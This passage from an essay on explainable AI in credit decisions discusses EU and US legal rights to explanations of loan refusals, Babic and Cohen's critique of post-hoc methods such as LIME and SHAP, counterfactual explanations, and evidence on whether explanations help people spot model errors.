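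Justification is the better tool for arguing about whether a lending policy is fair. But it doesn't help an applicant plan, which was Babic and Cohen's own objection to Hadfield. A good defence of the policy also doesn't show that the model followed it in her case.

One way to connect the two is to hold lenders to the reasons they give. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that human decisions are less opaque than those of AI systems, because people who give reasons often regulate their own behaviour to fit them. A loan officer who tells an applicant she was refused because of her debt will find it awkward to refuse her again once she has repaid it. A model doesn't adjust its later decisions in this way, but a lender could create a similar constraint by promising to approve anybody who fixes the stated problems within a year, so that false reasons in its refusal letters would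 cost it money.

*No Right to an Explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) argues that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, although explanations can sometimes serve important purposes. A loan refusal is one of the better cases for an explanation, because the applicant can often change her circumstances and apply again.

### What the law requires

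The leading European case began with a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month. As *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts, the operator refused the customer, known as CK, because she had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet, even though her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the agency had infringed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by not giving her meaningful information about the logic involved. A second court, responsible for enforcing that ruling, asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) what the agency had to do to comply.

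The CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025) that CK could require the agency to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to produce the credit profile. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her data the agency used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a description of every step. The Court suggested that telling her to what extent different data would have led to a different result could be enough. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much CK may see.

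Some national courts had previously required less. Górski describes rulings in Amsterdam and Austria that required companies to disclose only the general weights of the factors, not how those factors had affected the person who complained. The CJEU's standard concerns what the agency did with CK's own data, so a list of general weights probably doesn't meet it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had also decided that a credit score itself can count as an automated decision when the company that receives it draws strongly on it.

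Two newer EU laws also give people a right to an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems and have legal or similarly significant effects. A person who believes such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

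Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski argues that the recast Consumer Credit Directive provides it for consumer credit. Member states have to apply the directive's rules from 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can give her view and ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, which has to cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. This right to an explanation is broader than the GDPR's because it applies even if the assessment is only partly automated. But the directive, like the GDPR, doesn't define "logic", and Górski notes that the word could mean anything from the bare fact that the lender used AI to a full set of formulas.

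In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to the reasons for a refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give specific principal reasons, so the lender can't just say that the applicant's credit score was too low. The official commentary on the regulation adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. This is close to the CJEU's wording, but the American rule requires less detail. A lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or what would have changed the decision.

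The commentary also lets lenders that use a scoring system choose how to pick the principal reasons. They may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. As with the baseline for SHAP, this choice can affect which factors appear to matter most.

### The refused applicant and the CJEU's standard

Suppose the applicant with low income and high debt asks the lender to explain its refusal according to the CJEU's standard.

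The letter about her debt fails as an explanation because the checking program never used the debt figure and the minimum program used her income as well. The same language model that wrote the letter could produce an accurate one if the lender gave it the rule and asked for a plain summary.

The SHAP scores compare her with the average applicant, a comparison the lender never made when it refused her. They are also the same for all three programs, so they can't describe the procedure. A court might still accept scores like these as a rough account of the principles, because they show that both income and debt can affect decisions.

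A counterfactual explanation provides what the Court suggested. The lender would have approved her with both a high income and a low debt, but not with only one of the two. This is true whichever program the lender runs. But the explanation doesn't describe the procedure, and the Court left the national court to decide whether such information was enough in CK's case. For a model with many features, a single counterfactual also leaves out most of the ways different data could have changed the result, so explanation cards add a region around it.

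The rule, "approve if income is high and debt is low, otherwise refuse", comes closest to the standard. It names the data and shows how the lender combines them, and the applicant can work out the effect of any change herself. It is still slightly imprecise for the checking program, which used only her income. A lender that wanted to be completely accurate could write:

> We refused your application because your income is too low. If it had been high enough, we would still have refused because of your debts. We would have approved an applicant with a high income and low debts.

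This letter is a narrative explanation that is faithful to the checking program and no longer than the misleading letter. To write it, the lender needs to know the order in which the program reads the data, which it can get from the program. If the lender used a black box with only these four possible inputs, it could run all four and accurately write the letter's last sentence, but not its first. With hundreds of features, it could not even run every combination.

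An American notice could list both insufficient income and excessive debts as principal reasons. That would be better than the original letter, but the applicant might still think fixing either problem would be enough.

None of these explanations would justify the refusal. The applicant can know exactly how the lender used her data and still think it unreasonable to refuse people with a high income because of their debts.

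### Insincere by design

Babic and Cohen call post-hoc explanations "insincere-by-design" because the methods give people reasons that were not the grounds for the decision. This criticism goes further than saying the explanations can be inaccurate, though Babic and Cohen add that they don't mean to attribute intentions to an algorithm.

They illustrate this with an imaginary law school that selects students by college grade average and score on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. On invented data for 150 applicants, a simple model that separates admissions from refusals with a straight line makes nine mistakes, and a small neural network, which can draw a curved boundary, makes six. To explain the network's refusals, the school fits a straight line to part of the curve, as LIME might. The line and the curve almost coincide near the average applicant, but for someone with an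 LSAT score of 175, the line implies that a grade average of about 3.0 is enough, while the network requires about 3.4. An applicant who believed the explanation could raise her average to 3.2 and be refused again.

The school could fit a separate line for each applicant, which is how LIME normally works. But then two refused applicants might compare their explanations and find that each one's rule would have admitted the other. Babic and Cohen compare this with a man whose date tells him she won't go out with anyone under six feet tall. A month later, he learns she is seeing someone who is 5 feet 8.

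Babic and Cohen also compare an explanation algorithm to a court clerk. A prisoner asks why the judge denied him parole. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison, and gives the lack of one as the reason. The clerk doesn't know whether the judge cared about diplomas. If everyone who got parole had been wearing a blue T-shirt, that would have fitted the decisions equally well. Babic and Cohen argue that an explanation algorithm can't tell these two explanations apart.

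The charge is fair when an institution presents a local approximation as its general rule. The clerk comparison is weaker, because the clerk saw only the decisions that came up that morning. LIME runs the model on altered inputs, which is more like asking the judge to decide the case again with the prisoner in a different shirt. If the judge ignores shirts, the decision stays the same and the shirt gets little or no weight. Observational SHAP is more like the clerk, because it can give a share of the score to a feature the model never uses.

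Giving two people different local explanations also isn't necessarily insincere. A curve has different slopes at different points, so an extra LSAT point may help one applicant more than another. The woman on the date made a claim about all men under six feet, so a single exception showed it to be false.

Counterfactual explanations are the best reply to Babic and Cohen. Suppose the school tells the applicant with an LSAT score of 175 that the network would have admitted her with a grade average of 3.5. This helps her plan, and it is true whether software searched for the figure or a language model guessed it, as long as somebody ran the network with that grade average before telling her. Babic and Cohen partly accept this, saying that letting people try different inputs can have limited benefits and that they aim their argument more narrowly at algorithms such as LIME and SHAP.

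The benefits are limited partly because models change. The law school's boundary will move as the school adds data from new applicants, so this year's counterfactual may be wrong next year. A published formula also goes out of date when the school revises it.

More seriously, a true counterfactual can conceal discrimination. A lender that penalises certain postcodes could give every applicant a correct figure for how much more they would need to save. The applicants would know what to do but not that people in other postcodes had to save less. Somebody would have to compare many applicants, or rerun the model with only the postcode changed, to discover this.

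Babic and Cohen prefer interpretable models where they are practical. Their argument relies on a difference between people and algorithms. It would be unreasonable to require judges to report their true motives, because people often don't know them. An interpretable model has no such difficulty, since anybody can read how it gets from the features to the prediction. In one of their examples, the law school admits everyone for whom

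LSAT score / 100 + grade average / 2 > 3.5

With an interpretable model, an applicant with a perfect 4.0 grade average can work out that she needs an LSAT score above 150. Unlike Rudin, Babic and Cohen expect interpretable models to be less accurate in some cases, so they don't want to require them everywhere. They tentatively support banning opaque models in certain cases that involve democratic freedoms or procedural justice.

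### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

A loan applicant knows her own income and debts, so she is well placed to find mistakes in the figures a lender used. If the lender states those figures, she may notice that they include a loan she repaid last year. CK needed this kind of information to find out how she could have failed a credit check despite a good score.

It is harder to notice that the model has made a bad prediction from correct data. Somebody like Herbert, who sees the system's output and has to decide whether to follow it, usually has to do this. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a post on a statistics blog, distinguishes two ways an explanation can help such a person. It can help directly, by giving information about whether the prediction is right, such as its probability of being correct, or indirectly, by helping the person get more out of the information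 they already have. Feature scores help only indirectly. A loan officer who sees that income scored −1/8 still needs to know whether that is reasonable for this applicant.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them much more accurate, as happened to the volunteers who tried to predict GPT-4's answers. Readable models can have drawbacks too. In experiments published in 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. People who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its estimates. But displaying the workings made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspected that participants had too much information to process.

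The pneumonia model's readable asthma term did reveal a dangerous pattern, but the people who read that model had a different task. They were looking for faults in the model itself and knew how hospitals treat asthma, while the apartment participants had to judge one price at a time. A refused applicant might therefore benefit from a readable lending model even if she never looks at it, provided that the lender lets a regulator or a consumer group examine it.
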